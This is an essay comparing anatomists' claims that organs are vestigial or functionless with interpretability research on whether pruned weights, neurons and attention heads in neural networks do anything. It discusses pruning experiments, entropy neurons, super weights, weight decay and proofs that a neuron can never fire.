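Later research clearly reversed two of the list's 86 entries, the pituitary and the pineal, or a little over 2 per cent. Adding the appendix, the coccyx, the ear muscles and the cremaster brings the total to six, or 7 per cent. Both figures count every unexamined entry as correct, so neither is an error rate. A proper tally would also have to define an error, since Wiedersheim called these organs functionless only "wholly or in part". Until somebody does that work, the list is evidence that competent anatomists sometimes missed important functions, and in a few cases of how they missed them, but it is not enough to estimate how likely the next claim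 of this kind is to be wrong.

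## The view that "functionless" usually means "not yet tested"

Wiedersheim's list can't show how often claims of uselessness are wrong, but some people object to such claims on other grounds. They say that a researcher who calls a part functionless has only failed to find a function, and that the search may have been inadequate.

### Scadding's argument

The developmental biologist Steve Scadding made this case in 1981, in a four-page paper in the journal *Evolutionary Theory*. He accepted evolution but objected to one popular argument for it, which starts from the premise that certain organs do nothing. An anatomist who has looked hard for a function and found none hasn't shown that there is none, because someone may later find what he missed. The premise is therefore either an admission of ignorance or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Young Muslim Digest's *The Unlearning Evolutionists*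 (2012) quotes his conclusion that "it is not possible to unambiguously identify useless structures".

The idea was about a century old. The pamphlet *Rudimentary Organs* quotes Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, who wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that it is "almost impossible to prove that any structure, however rudimentary, is useless". *Evolution and Special Creation* quotes the embryologist Waldo Shumway, who thought it unwise "to call an organ functionless prematurely" and gave the hormone glands as an example.

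The strongest argument for this view is that a function is much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. A physiologist needs to find only one effect to show that an organ does something, but to show that it does nothing, she would have to rule out every effect, at every age, in every season and under every kind of stress. Immunologists, for example, misjudged the thymus because they had removed it only from adults.

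### Naylor's reply

The palaeontologist Bruce Naylor replied in the same journal in 1982 that Scadding had confused "vestigial" with "useless". Darwin had written that an organ might lose one function and keep another, or take on a new one. The human coccyx still has some function, but it no longer serves as a tail for balance or grasping, so Naylor called it "a functional, vestigial organ". He also listed many features, from many kinds of animals, that he considered functionless. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that responds to creationist arguments, quotes the exchange at length.

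Scadding replied that Naylor was the one changing the definition. He cited a medical dictionary, Darwin's phrase "bearing the stamp of inutility" and Wiedersheim's "wholly or in part functionless". According to the TalkOrigins Archive, he did not address Naylor's list of examples.

Wiedersheim's definitions show that Naylor was right about the word. Darwin, too, described rudimentary organs as either quite useless or "almost useless", like the wings that an ostrich uses as sails. Phil Senter, in *Vestigial Structures Exist Even Within the Creationist Paradigm* (2010), thinks that Darwin assumed such organs were useless, but he agrees that biologists no longer use uselessness to test whether an organ is vestigial.

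However, this doesn't address Scadding's main point. If the coccyx is both vestigial and useful, that doesn't settle whether anyone can show an organ to be useless. The TalkOrigins Archive has a better answer. It proposes that a structure has no function in a given environment if having it makes no statistically significant difference to survival or reproduction. Biologists can measure both, so the evidence is more than a failure to think of a use. The archive's *Claim CB360* (2003) describes the test more simply, as finding out whether organisms with the organ survive better than organisms without it.

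This test can miss small effects. Suppose 50 per cent of animals without an organ survive their first year, compared with 51 per cent of those with it. A biologist would need about 39,000 animals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 100 in each, she would almost certainly find no significant difference, and under the proposed rule she would have to say the organ has no function, even though natural selection acting on a large population over many generations could still preserve it.

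She can properly report only that, in these conditions, the organ changes survival by no more than a certain amount. That is a scientific finding about an absence, which Scadding thought impossible, but it is a weaker claim than calling the organ useless.

### The claim that every organ on the list has a function

Creationists often quote Scadding's paper, but some omit his view that organs such as the appendix are evidence of common descent because they correspond to organs in other species. He denied only that their supposed uselessness adds to this evidence.

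Many creationists also go much further than he did. In 1974 Henry Morris wrote that practically all the supposedly vestigial organs in humans had definite uses. Jerry Bergman and George Howe titled their 1990 book *"Vestigial Organs" Are Fully Functional*. Young Muslim Digest claims that every organ on Wiedersheim's list turned out to have a very important function. SermonAudio's description of a 2014 Bergman talk, *There Are No Vestigial Organs with Dr Jerry Bergman 2*, starts from the familiar figure of 180 and concludes that there are none.

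Scadding's argument supports none of this. If failing to find a function doesn't show that an organ is useless, it doesn't show that the organ is useful either, so each organ would need its own evidence. Even finding a function for every organ would not show that none is vestigial, because a vestigial organ can still have a use. Senter gives the example of pythons, which jab rivals with the tiny remains of their hind legs.

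The claim also describes the list poorly. Godfried Roomans, a professor at Uppsala University, came closest to checking all 86 entries, in comments published by VoF. He concluded that 11 have functions, that 25 are doubtful or impossible to identify from Wiedersheim's terms, and that 45 to 50 still count as vestigial. Some of the 11 are plain mistakes. The styloid process, a spike of bone below the ear, anchors muscles that move the tongue and throat, and Roomans said anatomists should have known this in 1895. But he called a small pit at the back of the tongue a textbook case of lost function. It marks where the thyroid began to form in the embryo, and it does nothing afterwards.

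Eleven out of 86 is about 13 per cent, or 18 per cent of the entries that Roomans felt able to judge. But Scadding could fairly object to how Roomans judged some of them. Roomans inferred that certain nerve branches had no known function because he could not find them in any of his neuroanatomy books. That may well be true, but the inference rests only on what those books cover. His survey refutes the claim that every organ has a known use, but it doesn't show how many of the organs without a known use have an undiscovered one.

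### The Junk DNA Hypothesis

Some researchers now make Scadding's kind of objection about neural networks. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) make it most explicitly in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*. Engineers had found that they could delete many of a language model's smallest weights with little loss of performance, and many concluded that these weights were superfluous. Yin and colleagues argued that the engineers had tested the models on tasks that were too easy.

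The name comes from genetics. About 2 per cent of human DNA codes for proteins, and biologists nicknamed the rest "junk". Some of it turned out to regulate genes, though biologists still dispute how much does anything.

The researchers used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills gaps in text, and Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot model with 7 or 13 billion weights. They deleted the weights closest to zero, a few per cent at first and then more, and measured how performance changed. They defined task difficulty in six ways.

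| What the researchers varied | Easiest version | Hardest version | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for further training on the task | Plenty | Little | RoBERTa |
| Answer options per question | Two | Four | Vicuna |
| Text supplied with the question | A short passage containing the answer | None | Vicuna |
| Worked examples shown first | Five | None | Vicuna |
| How far the model fell short of people | 18 per cent (everyday physical reasoning) | 60 per cent (science questions) | Vicuna |
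| Type of answer | Choose an option | State a fact | Vicuna |

In each case, deleting small weights did more damage on the harder versions. Vicuna could lose up to 14 per cent of its weights without any drop in accuracy when five worked examples preceded a multiple-choice question, but the same deletion lowered its accuracy when there were no examples. Someone who had tested only the easier version would have called those weights dispensable.

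Part of the pattern probably comes from how the researchers measured harm. They divided the drop in performance by the original performance, which exaggerates the effect of adding answer options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest. It will get 70 per cent right with two options and 55 per cent with four. If pruning reduces what it knows to 30 per cent, its scores fall to 65 and 47.5 per cent, which are relative drops of 7 and 14 per cent. The model has lost the same knowledge in both cases, but the damage looks about twice as large with four options. This doesn't explain the result with worked examples, where the number of options stayed the same.

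Yin and colleagues also asked whether further training could repair the damage. They trained several versions of RoBERTa on particular tasks. In one, they deleted the small weights and kept them at zero. In another, they let the deleted weights grow back. Both did worse than versions that started with the small weights in place. The researchers could also freeze 90 per cent of the weights on easier tasks, and up to 70 per cent on harder ones, without any visible loss, which suggests that the original values mattered more than the freedom to adjust them.

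They called the damage irreversible, which is too strong. They tried to repair it with training data for a single task, a tiny amount compared with the text RoBERTa was first trained on. Longer training on general text might have restored what the model lost. They also ran these repair tests only on RoBERTa, not on the larger Vicuna.

### Does every small weight have a function?

Harm from deleting many weights at once doesn't show that each of them was doing something. Suppose a researcher deletes a million small weights and the model then answers fewer hard questions correctly. The result would be the same whether each weight had made a tiny contribution or only 10,000 of them had affected the answers.

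Physiologists who removed the thyroid and parathyroids together wrongly blamed the convulsions on losing the thyroid. Yin and colleagues likewise removed a large group of weights at once, so their experiment doesn't show which weights mattered.

One way to find out would be to search among the small weights for a large set that the model can lose without harm, even on the hardest tasks. Yin and colleagues came closest when they tried two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, that don't choose weights by size alone. Wanda, for example, also takes into account the typical size of the numbers a weight multiplies. Performance still fell more on hard tasks than on easy ones. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of deleting the smallest weights, but the researchers were still deleting weights in bulk.

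The experiments therefore show less than the paper's title suggests. They show that a group of weights can seem dispensable on one task and matter on another, but they provide no evidence that every weight in the group does something.

The small weights may matter more for recalling facts than for handling difficult tasks. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), Nan Zhang and colleagues tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and found that removing weights hurt its memory for facts more than its reasoning. This fits some of the earlier results, since Vicuna's performance fell most when it had to answer without a passage to consult. If they are right, an easy question about an obscure fact might reveal the damage better than a hard puzzle.

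### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

A researcher can also miss a component's function by measuring the wrong kind of effect. To find out what a neuron in the last layer does, people often calculate which words its output makes more or less likely. They multiply that output by the weights that turn the model's final vector into a score for each word. If no score changes much, the neuron seems to do nothing.

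In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that look inert by this measure. They called them entropy neurons because the neurons change the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how widely it spreads probability over the possible words. These neurons act almost entirely through the final normalisation step.

In the earlier normalisation example, the vector has only two numbers. Suppose the next word must be "tea" or "coffee", the score for "tea" is twice the normalised first number, and the score for "coffee" is always zero. The second number affects neither score directly.

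Without the neuron, the vector is (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). "Tea" scores 2, so its probability is e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent.

Now the neuron adds (0, 4). A test of its direct effect on the scores would find none, because it changes only the second number. But the vector is now (3, 4), which normalisation turns into (0.6, 0.8), so "tea" scores 1.2 and its probability falls to 77 per cent.

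This is useful when the favourite is often wrong. The neuron raises the loss by 0.136 (from 0.127 to 0.263) when the next word is "tea" and lowers it by 0.664 (from 2.127 to 1.463) when the next word is "coffee". It therefore lowers the average loss if "tea" is wrong more than about 17 per cent of the time. At that threshold the increases and decreases cancel, so deleting the neuron would change every prediction but leave the average loss the same.

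Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism in real models by ablating the neurons in two ways. In one, they let the normalisation step recalculate the vector's length. In the other, they held the rescaling at its original value, and most of the effect disappeared. They found such neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion weights.

Later researchers have supported this account and added to it. In 2025 Luca Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation, and found that entropy neurons no longer had their effect. The same year Zineddine Tighidet and colleagues found that when a text contradicts something the model learned in training, these neurons make the model less likely to copy its answer from the text. They also found that ablating the neurons changes what the model writes.

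Nobody seems to have declared these neurons inert before their function came to light, so their case differs from that of the pituitary. Researchers noticed them partly because they have unusually large weights. Training usually includes a small penalty for large weights, so the weights of a neuron that achieved nothing would tend to shrink. Wiedersheim reasoned in much the same way about the rich blood supply of the adrenals. Still, someone could correctly calculate which words one of these neurons favours, check nothing else, and wrongly conclude that it is inert. An ordinary ablation that measured the loss would usually have caught the error.

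### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, deleted one particular weight from Llama-7B, which has almost 7 billion. The model then wrote gibberish and did little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests.

The weight is in the feed-forward step of an early layer. It helps produce one enormous number in the running vector, and that number persists through most of the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to very common words such as "the". When the researchers restored the number, the model recovered only part of its accuracy, so the weight must have had other effects too.

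Yu and colleagues also deleted about 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, and accuracy barely changed. Size was therefore a poor guide to importance even among the largest weights. The experiment supports people who think most weights are individually dispensable as much as it supports people who warn against assuming it.

Researchers have since found something similar in larger components. Many newer models have layers divided into blocks called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. In 2025 Zunhai Su and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it began to produce repetitive, uninformative text.

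Both groups found these components by looking for extreme numbers inside the model, which takes little time. A researcher who instead deleted a million of Llama-7B's weights at random, one at a time, would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including the super weight. She would probably conclude that no single weight matters.

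## The view that trained networks carry leftovers, as bodies do

The human body contains apparent leftovers, such as the vomeronasal organ and the remnants of embryonic ducts. Someone who starts from these will conclude that a part of a neural network may exist only because of how the network developed, so finding it in the finished network doesn't prove that the network uses it. People who warn against calling a part useless tend to think instead of the pituitary or the thymus.

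Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued for this view in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her title refers to researchers who try to explain a finished network without looking at how training produced it. She suggested that some structures in a network, like the human tailbone, have "become vestigial over the course of training". Others might be side effects that never did anything, which is what she believed about junk DNA.

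One reason to expect leftovers is that a language model works differently at different stages of training. Trott's *How a model got its weights* (2026) describes research in which models first predicted words mainly from how common they are, then from the word just before, and then from gradually longer strings. Parts that served a cruder method might survive after a better one replaces it.

Saphra also warned that when ablating part of a finished network does harm, a researcher may credit the part with a function it doesn't have. The immunologists who misjudged the thymus made the opposite mistake and missed a real function. Removing a part gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, and that alone may make them malfunction. Setting the neuron that always outputs 3 to zero may do damage this way. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*,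 Saphra imagined a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may have something to do with French, or it may simply interact strongly with many other parts.

Her remedy is to repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra and her colleagues saw this in a model that fills gaps in text, which improved quickly at difficult grammar immediately after a certain internal structure formed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Saphra, report in *Position* that the researchers also changed when the structure formed, and that this confirmed it led to the improvement. Saphra accepts that such experiments are necessary, because watching a network train can't by itself establish what causes what.

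### Class-selective neurons

Saphra's main example comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as cats and lorries. Some of their neurons respond strongly to one class and hardly at all to the rest. Saphra told Quanta that if researchers prevent a network from developing such neurons, its performance improves, so this selectivity might be "a vestigial property".

The experiment is in Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They scored each neuron's selectivity as

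(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation for its favourite class and b its average for all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty to the loss in proportion to the network's average score, so that training itself pushed selectivity down. They trained 20 copies of a network at each strength of penalty.

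| Network and pictures | Selectivity divided by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | Rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20 | Changed by only about 2 per cent |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5 | Fell by 0.5 per cent |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10 | Fell by about 1 per cent |

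Saphra's description therefore fits only one of the three networks. The other two performed about as well or slightly worse with less selectivity. Biderman and colleagues also generalize too far when they write that selective neurons turned out to damage performance.

The experiment also doesn't show that the selective neurons were idle. Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks whose neurons were less selective, rather than removing neurons from an existing network, and the new networks classified the pictures in some other way. A network can evidently do without much selectivity if it never develops it, but the selective neurons in an ordinary network may still help it classify pictures. Similarly, people manage well without a palmaris longus, but the muscle still pulls on the wrist in people who have one.

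In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, came closer to testing whether the neurons are vestigial. They followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs (passes through the training pictures). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it then fell for a few epochs and levelled off above zero, while in the last layers it stayed high.

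The researchers ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In most of the early and middle layers, this did more harm near the start of training than later. In the finished network, it did less harm than ablating neurons at random, except in the last layers, but that doesn't mean it did no harm. Even near the start, random ablation did more harm in the early and middle layers, so the selective neurons there were never the most important.

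The group also began penalising selectivity at different points in training. Networks penalised heavily from the start ended up clearly less accurate, while those penalised from the end of the first epoch or later did almost as well as normal ones. The researchers concluded that the selective neurons in a trained network are "vestigial remains of early training", which had once been necessary for learning.

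The penalty was large, however. At an average selectivity of 0.35, which Leavitt and Morcos found in an ordinary ResNet18, it would have added 7 to the loss, about the loss of a network that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1000 ≈ 6.9). A penalty that large might have disrupted early training in other ways. When the group made the penalty one-twentieth as strong, applying it from the start of training made little difference.

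The neurons can still fairly be called vestigial, because selectivity declined and they came to matter less than before. Naylor called the coccyx vestigial in the same sense, and the neurons, like the coccyx, may still do something.

### Abilities that fade during training

A network can also lose a whole ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. They showed small transformers eight handwritten characters with labels, then a ninth character to label. A network could copy the label of a matching character among the eight, or recall the ninth character's label from training.

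To see which method a network used, the researchers replaced the labels with randomly assigned 0s and 1s, so the network could not answer from memory. The networks learned to pass this test and then, after much longer training, began to fail it. Their training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change.

When a network loses the ability to learn from context, some of the heads behind that ability can stay in use rather than sit idle. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found this in a network with two layers of attention heads, described in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. While the network was learning from context, first-layer heads passed information from each token to the next. Second-layer heads, called induction heads, used that information to find the matching character and copy the label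 after it. Later the network had stored which label went with the character, and it located that label in the input and copied it. The first-layer heads had changed their behaviour, but the second-layer heads were still copying labels.

The researchers confirmed this by putting the second layer of the final network into earlier checkpoints, including some from when in-context learning was strongest. Each hybrid made from a checkpoint after the first stage of training behaved much like the original. The induction heads were therefore still in use after the ability they once supported had disappeared. Wiedersheim would have put them in class C, with the organs whose function had changed.

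Language models show a similar change. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks individual attention heads during training and reports that many start as induction heads and gradually become "function vector" heads, which carry information about what task the examples illustrate. No head changed in the opposite direction. A researcher who knew only such a head's early role would be wrong about what it does in the finished model.

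The two experiments on fading used small networks and artificial data. In 2023 Singh's group noted that nobody had yet documented the same fading in a large language model. They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights could prevent it in their own networks.

Another experiment shows training removing a method that a network had used to solve a task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to zero at 113, as a clock's does at twelve. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised those answers but failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

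By then the network had learned to represent each number as a set of angles and to add the angles. Nanda and colleagues worked out this method in enough detail to measure it separately from the memorised answers. They found that it had formed gradually while the network still failed on unseen pairs. The sudden improvement came later, during what they call clean-up, when weight decay (a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every training step) removed the memorised answers.

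*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same overlapping stages of memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up in a network trained on another kind of mathematical operation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes an explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two.

The clean-up may have been incomplete. In Nanda's finished network, the first layer of weights represented each number at six frequencies, which set how fast the angle turns as the number increases, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Performance improved slightly when the researchers removed everything except those five. The sixth frequency is perhaps the best candidate here for a functionless leftover in a finished network, but it may never have had a use. Earlier checkpoints could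 show whether anything once depended on it.

### Parts needed only for learning

A network might need a part to learn a task but not to perform it, much as an eye needs certain blood vessels while it forms in the embryo but not afterward.

Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, simulated networks of 2,000 brain cells learning to tell two kinds of signal apart. Some networks also had 40 fast cells that carried information directly from input to output, modeled on von Economo neurons, a large type of neuron found in the human brain. The task was learned by 49 of the 50 networks with the fast cells and 35 of the 50 without them. Among the networks that learned it, accuracy was about the same with or without the fast cells.

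Keskin then removed the extra cells from 20 trained networks. Sixteen lost no accuracy and three lost a little, but the last fell from 98.9 to 62.0 per cent. Someone who tested only one network would probably have concluded that the cells were inert, or with bad luck that they were indispensable, and would have missed that they made learning more reliable.

It isn't clear how much more reliable the special cells make training. In another of Keskin's experiments, all 13 networks trained without the cells learned the task, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the true failure rate were 30 per cent. When Keskin retrained the first 25 of the original 50 without the cells, only two failed. If the original runs had the same results, 13 of the other 25 must have failed, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in a thousand times. Keskin also points out that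 ordinary direct connections might have helped as much as the special cells, and calls testing this the most important experiment still to do.

### How long a leftover can last

Weight decay makes it possible to estimate how quickly an abandoned part of a network will disappear. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. If a weight no longer affects the loss, its gradient is zero and only decay acts on it. In the usual version, each step multiplies the weight by

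1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and λ is the strength of the decay.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, which are common settings for language models, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99997. The weight halves in about 23,000 steps (ln 2 / 0.00003) and falls to 5 per cent of its original size in 100,000. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, so an unused weight in their network would halve in about 690 steps. Clean-up in a language model is likely to be much slower.

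The influence of an unused part can fade faster than its weights do. A simple neuron's contribution to the running sum depends on its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weights, so if both halve, the contribution falls to a quarter. After 100,000 steps at the language-model settings, the contribution would be about 0.25 per cent of its original size.

But a leftover can last much longer than this. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which also slows decay. If the rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, a weight that is unused throughout keeps 22 per cent of its size, and one that falls out of use for the last 10,000 steps keeps more than 98 per cent. Whatever is left when training stops stays in the model. Developers also commonly exempt some values from decay, such as the constants added to a neuron's input and the scaling factors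 in the normalisation steps.

Few weights have a gradient of exactly zero. A part that helps with one rare kind of text gets a small gradient whenever that text appears. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny but steady gradient can move a weight by nearly the full learning rate, η, in one step. Weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight of 0.02 by only 0.002η per step. A weight that helps only slightly can therefore survive decay. But the random choice of training text also produces gradients that move weights without improving the network, so a weight's survival doesn't prove that it helps.

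The same arithmetic casts doubt on whether the class-selective neurons are leftovers. Ranadive and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. They also used momentum, which carries nine-tenths of each update into the next and makes decay about ten times as fast. At that rate, an unused weight would halve in about 6,900 steps, or less than one and a half epochs. Yet selectivity fell for only a few epochs, then held roughly steady for most of the remaining 80 or so. If training had stopped using these neurons, we would expect them to keep fading, at least until the learning rate dropped. Gradients may still have been maintaining them. This inference is uncertain because ResNets normalise each neuron separately, which can hide shrinkage in the weights that feed it.

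### Checkpoints and repeated training runs

Anatomists usually have to infer an organ's history from other species, as Wiedersheim inferred the pineal gland's from reptiles. But living reptiles aren't human ancestors, and their organs have had as long to change as ours. A researcher studying a neural network can examine its earlier forms directly if someone saved checkpoints during training.

Saphra complained to Quanta that companies rarely release checkpoints, but some developers do. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from the Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families of language models. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI has published 267 checkpoints for a single model.

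Trott and a colleague looked for attention heads that help Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", and ablated them at every checkpoint. Early in training, this made no difference because the models couldn't yet do the task. Later it did harm, and this continued until the end of training. If a head had become vestigial, we would expect the harm to appear and then fade. Even that pattern would leave some doubt, since another head might have begun to do the same work.

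Fading seems to be uncommon in at least one model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features, recurring patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, across 32 Pythia checkpoints. Features already present in the random starting weights gradually decayed, but in the smaller of the two models studied, most features that formed during training were present in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

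That figure is high, given that 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, roughly when such features began to form. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in 21 of the 32, or 66 per cent. Many features must therefore have lasted nearly as long as they could. This counts against the idea that features routinely fall out of use during training, but it doesn't show that the model was still using every surviving feature, because a leftover that decayed slowly would survive too.

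Researchers can also retrain the same network from different random weights and see whether a structure returns. Biderman and colleagues cite research finding that the broad mechanism behind an ability stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the individual neurons involved changed considerably. A particular neuron may therefore be essential or useless only by accident of one training run.

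If a structure is stronger in some training runs than in others, and an ability is stronger in the same runs, the two are probably linked. A structure that appears in every run is harder to interpret, because the network may need it or training may produce it as a side effect, much as development gives men nipples.

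## The view that networks can be tested directly, so anatomy is a poor guide

Wiedersheim inferred what organs did from their size, form and history because he had few other ways to find out. A researcher can test part of a network by removing it and running the network again. One could therefore argue that we can learn little from Wiedersheim's mistakes about claims that a neuron or a weight is inert.

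Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, listed the advantages of studying them rather than brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, without measurement noise, and return to the same neurons later. He knows every connection and its strength. He can switch a neuron off, force it on or edit a single weight. Colleagues elsewhere can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in an animal soon loses access to it. Most of these points apply to other organs too. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah likened himself and his colleagues to anatomists performing the first dissections, but warned readers to take such analogies "with a big grain of salt".

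### Experiments on bodies and on networks

| Task | Anatomists in 1893 | Biologists today | Researchers who have a network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record what each part is doing | Hardly ever | Many cells at once, rarely all | Every value, for any input |
| Map the connections | Larger nerves and vessels | Complete maps for a few small animals' nervous systems | Every connection and its strength |
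| Remove a part | Whole organs, in animals | Organs, genes or chosen types of cell | Anything down to one weight |
| Restore it | Grafts and extracts, for a few glands | Grafts; some cells can be switched off and on | Exactly |
| Compare identical subjects | No | Inbred animals, nearly identical | Exact copies |
| Vary the conditions | A few at a time | Many, at some cost | Millions of inputs |

Biologists have closed part of the gap since Wiedersheim's time. Miller could graft a thymus from a mouse of the same inbred strain and see immunity return. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to silence those neurons briefly and then let them work again. But nobody can return an adult mouse to birth and let it grow up again with its thymus. A researcher can run a network on the same million sentences with and without an attention head, and nothing else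 will differ between the two runs.

A complete set of these experiments would take a lot of computing, even though each one takes little. If testing a weight took one second, testing each of Llama-7B's nearly 7 billion weights would take one machine more than 200 years. A thousand machines could finish in about eleven weeks, but testing every pair of weights would require more than 20 quintillion further experiments. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the many commercial models whose weights are secret.

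The lack of removal experiments explains quite well why Wiedersheim was wrong about the pituitary and the pineal. But better instruments would not have helped the immunologists who removed the thymus only from adults.

### Proving that a neuron can never fire

Scadding argued that nobody can show a structure to be useless. For part of a network, a researcher sometimes can.

The simplest way to prove that part of a network does nothing is to try every input. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained adds two numbers between 0 and 112, so it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher could remove a component, run all of them and see whether any answer changed.

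A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method which only runs the model and looks at the results must, in the worst case, try every text. A practical proof therefore has to use the weights.

The simple kind of neuron described earlier is called a ReLU neuron (for "rectified linear unit"). It fires only if the total

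w · x + b

is positive. Here x is the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward step, w is the neuron's list of weights, w · x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant called the bias.

Normalisation limits how large the weighted sum can be. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average from each of its d numbers, then rescales them so that their squares average 1, or very slightly less. The squares therefore add up to at most d, so the vector's length is at most √d.

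The network then usually multiplies each number by a trained value, the gain, and adds another, the shift. We can fold both into the neuron by multiplying each weight by its input's gain and adding to the bias the sum of each original weight times its input's shift. The neuron's output stays the same, but w and b now apply to a vector whose length is at most √d.

A weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, and it then equals the product of their lengths. If |w| is the length of the weight vector, the sum can't exceed |w|√d. The neuron can therefore never fire if

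b < −|w|√d

Suppose d is 4,096 and |w| is 0.5. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so the weighted sum is at most 32. If the bias is −40, the total never rises above −8 and the neuron outputs zero. This holds for every possible string of tokens, and no anatomist has had comparable evidence about an organ.

With a bias of −5, the length limit can't rule out firing, because an input might bring the weighted sum above 5. But the neuron may still never fire. Suppose all 4,096 weights equal 1/128, which again gives a length of 0.5. The numbers in the normalised vector add up to zero, because the network has subtracted their average, so the weighted sum is always zero and the neuron never fires.

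*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) describes an inert direction caused by layer normalisation. Anyone can read it off a single parameter of a pretrained transformer. The direction exists before training begins, so it can't be left over from an earlier stage of training.

Many neurons are probably neither provably silent nor regularly active. If the input pointed in a random direction, the weighted sum in the example would typically be about 0.5 above or below zero. A neuron with a bias of −5 would need a sum ten times that size to fire, so it would look dead on almost any sample. But real inputs aren't random, and some rare text might make it fire. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, left this possibility open for the many neurons that stayed silent on their sample of text.

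### Deleting neurons without changing the output

The length limit treats every direction as possible, but the earlier layers of a network may be unable to produce most of them. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, accounted for the earlier layers by describing each ReLU neuron with a set of equations that includes a switch, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. They then used standard optimisation software to find the largest total that any picture could give each neuron. If that total was negative, they deleted the neuron, and the smaller network gave exactly the same output as the original.

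"Any picture" meant any arrangement of black, white or grey pixels, including random noise. The networks classified handwritten digits and had two layers, each with 25, 50 or 100 neurons. With 100 in each layer and a light penalty on the size of the weights during training, the researchers could delete about 30 of the 200 neurons. The network was slightly more accurate than one trained without the penalty (98.1 against 98.0 per cent). A penalty five times as strong let them delete about 62 neurons, but accuracy fell to 97.1 per cent.

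No neuron could be deleted from any of the 93 networks trained without a penalty. The penalty made a neuron's weights much smaller than its bias, so a negative bias could keep the neuron off for every picture. The number of inert neurons in a network can therefore depend heavily on how it was trained.

*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) made the search much faster. The researchers noted that it is harder to prove that a neuron never fires than that it sometimes does, since one picture is enough to show that it fires. The same imbalance makes it easier to find an organ's function than to rule one out. Their program therefore looked for pictures that would switch on as many of the apparently silent neurons as possible. When it could prove that no such picture remained, the neurons still on its list were inactive for every allowed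 picture.

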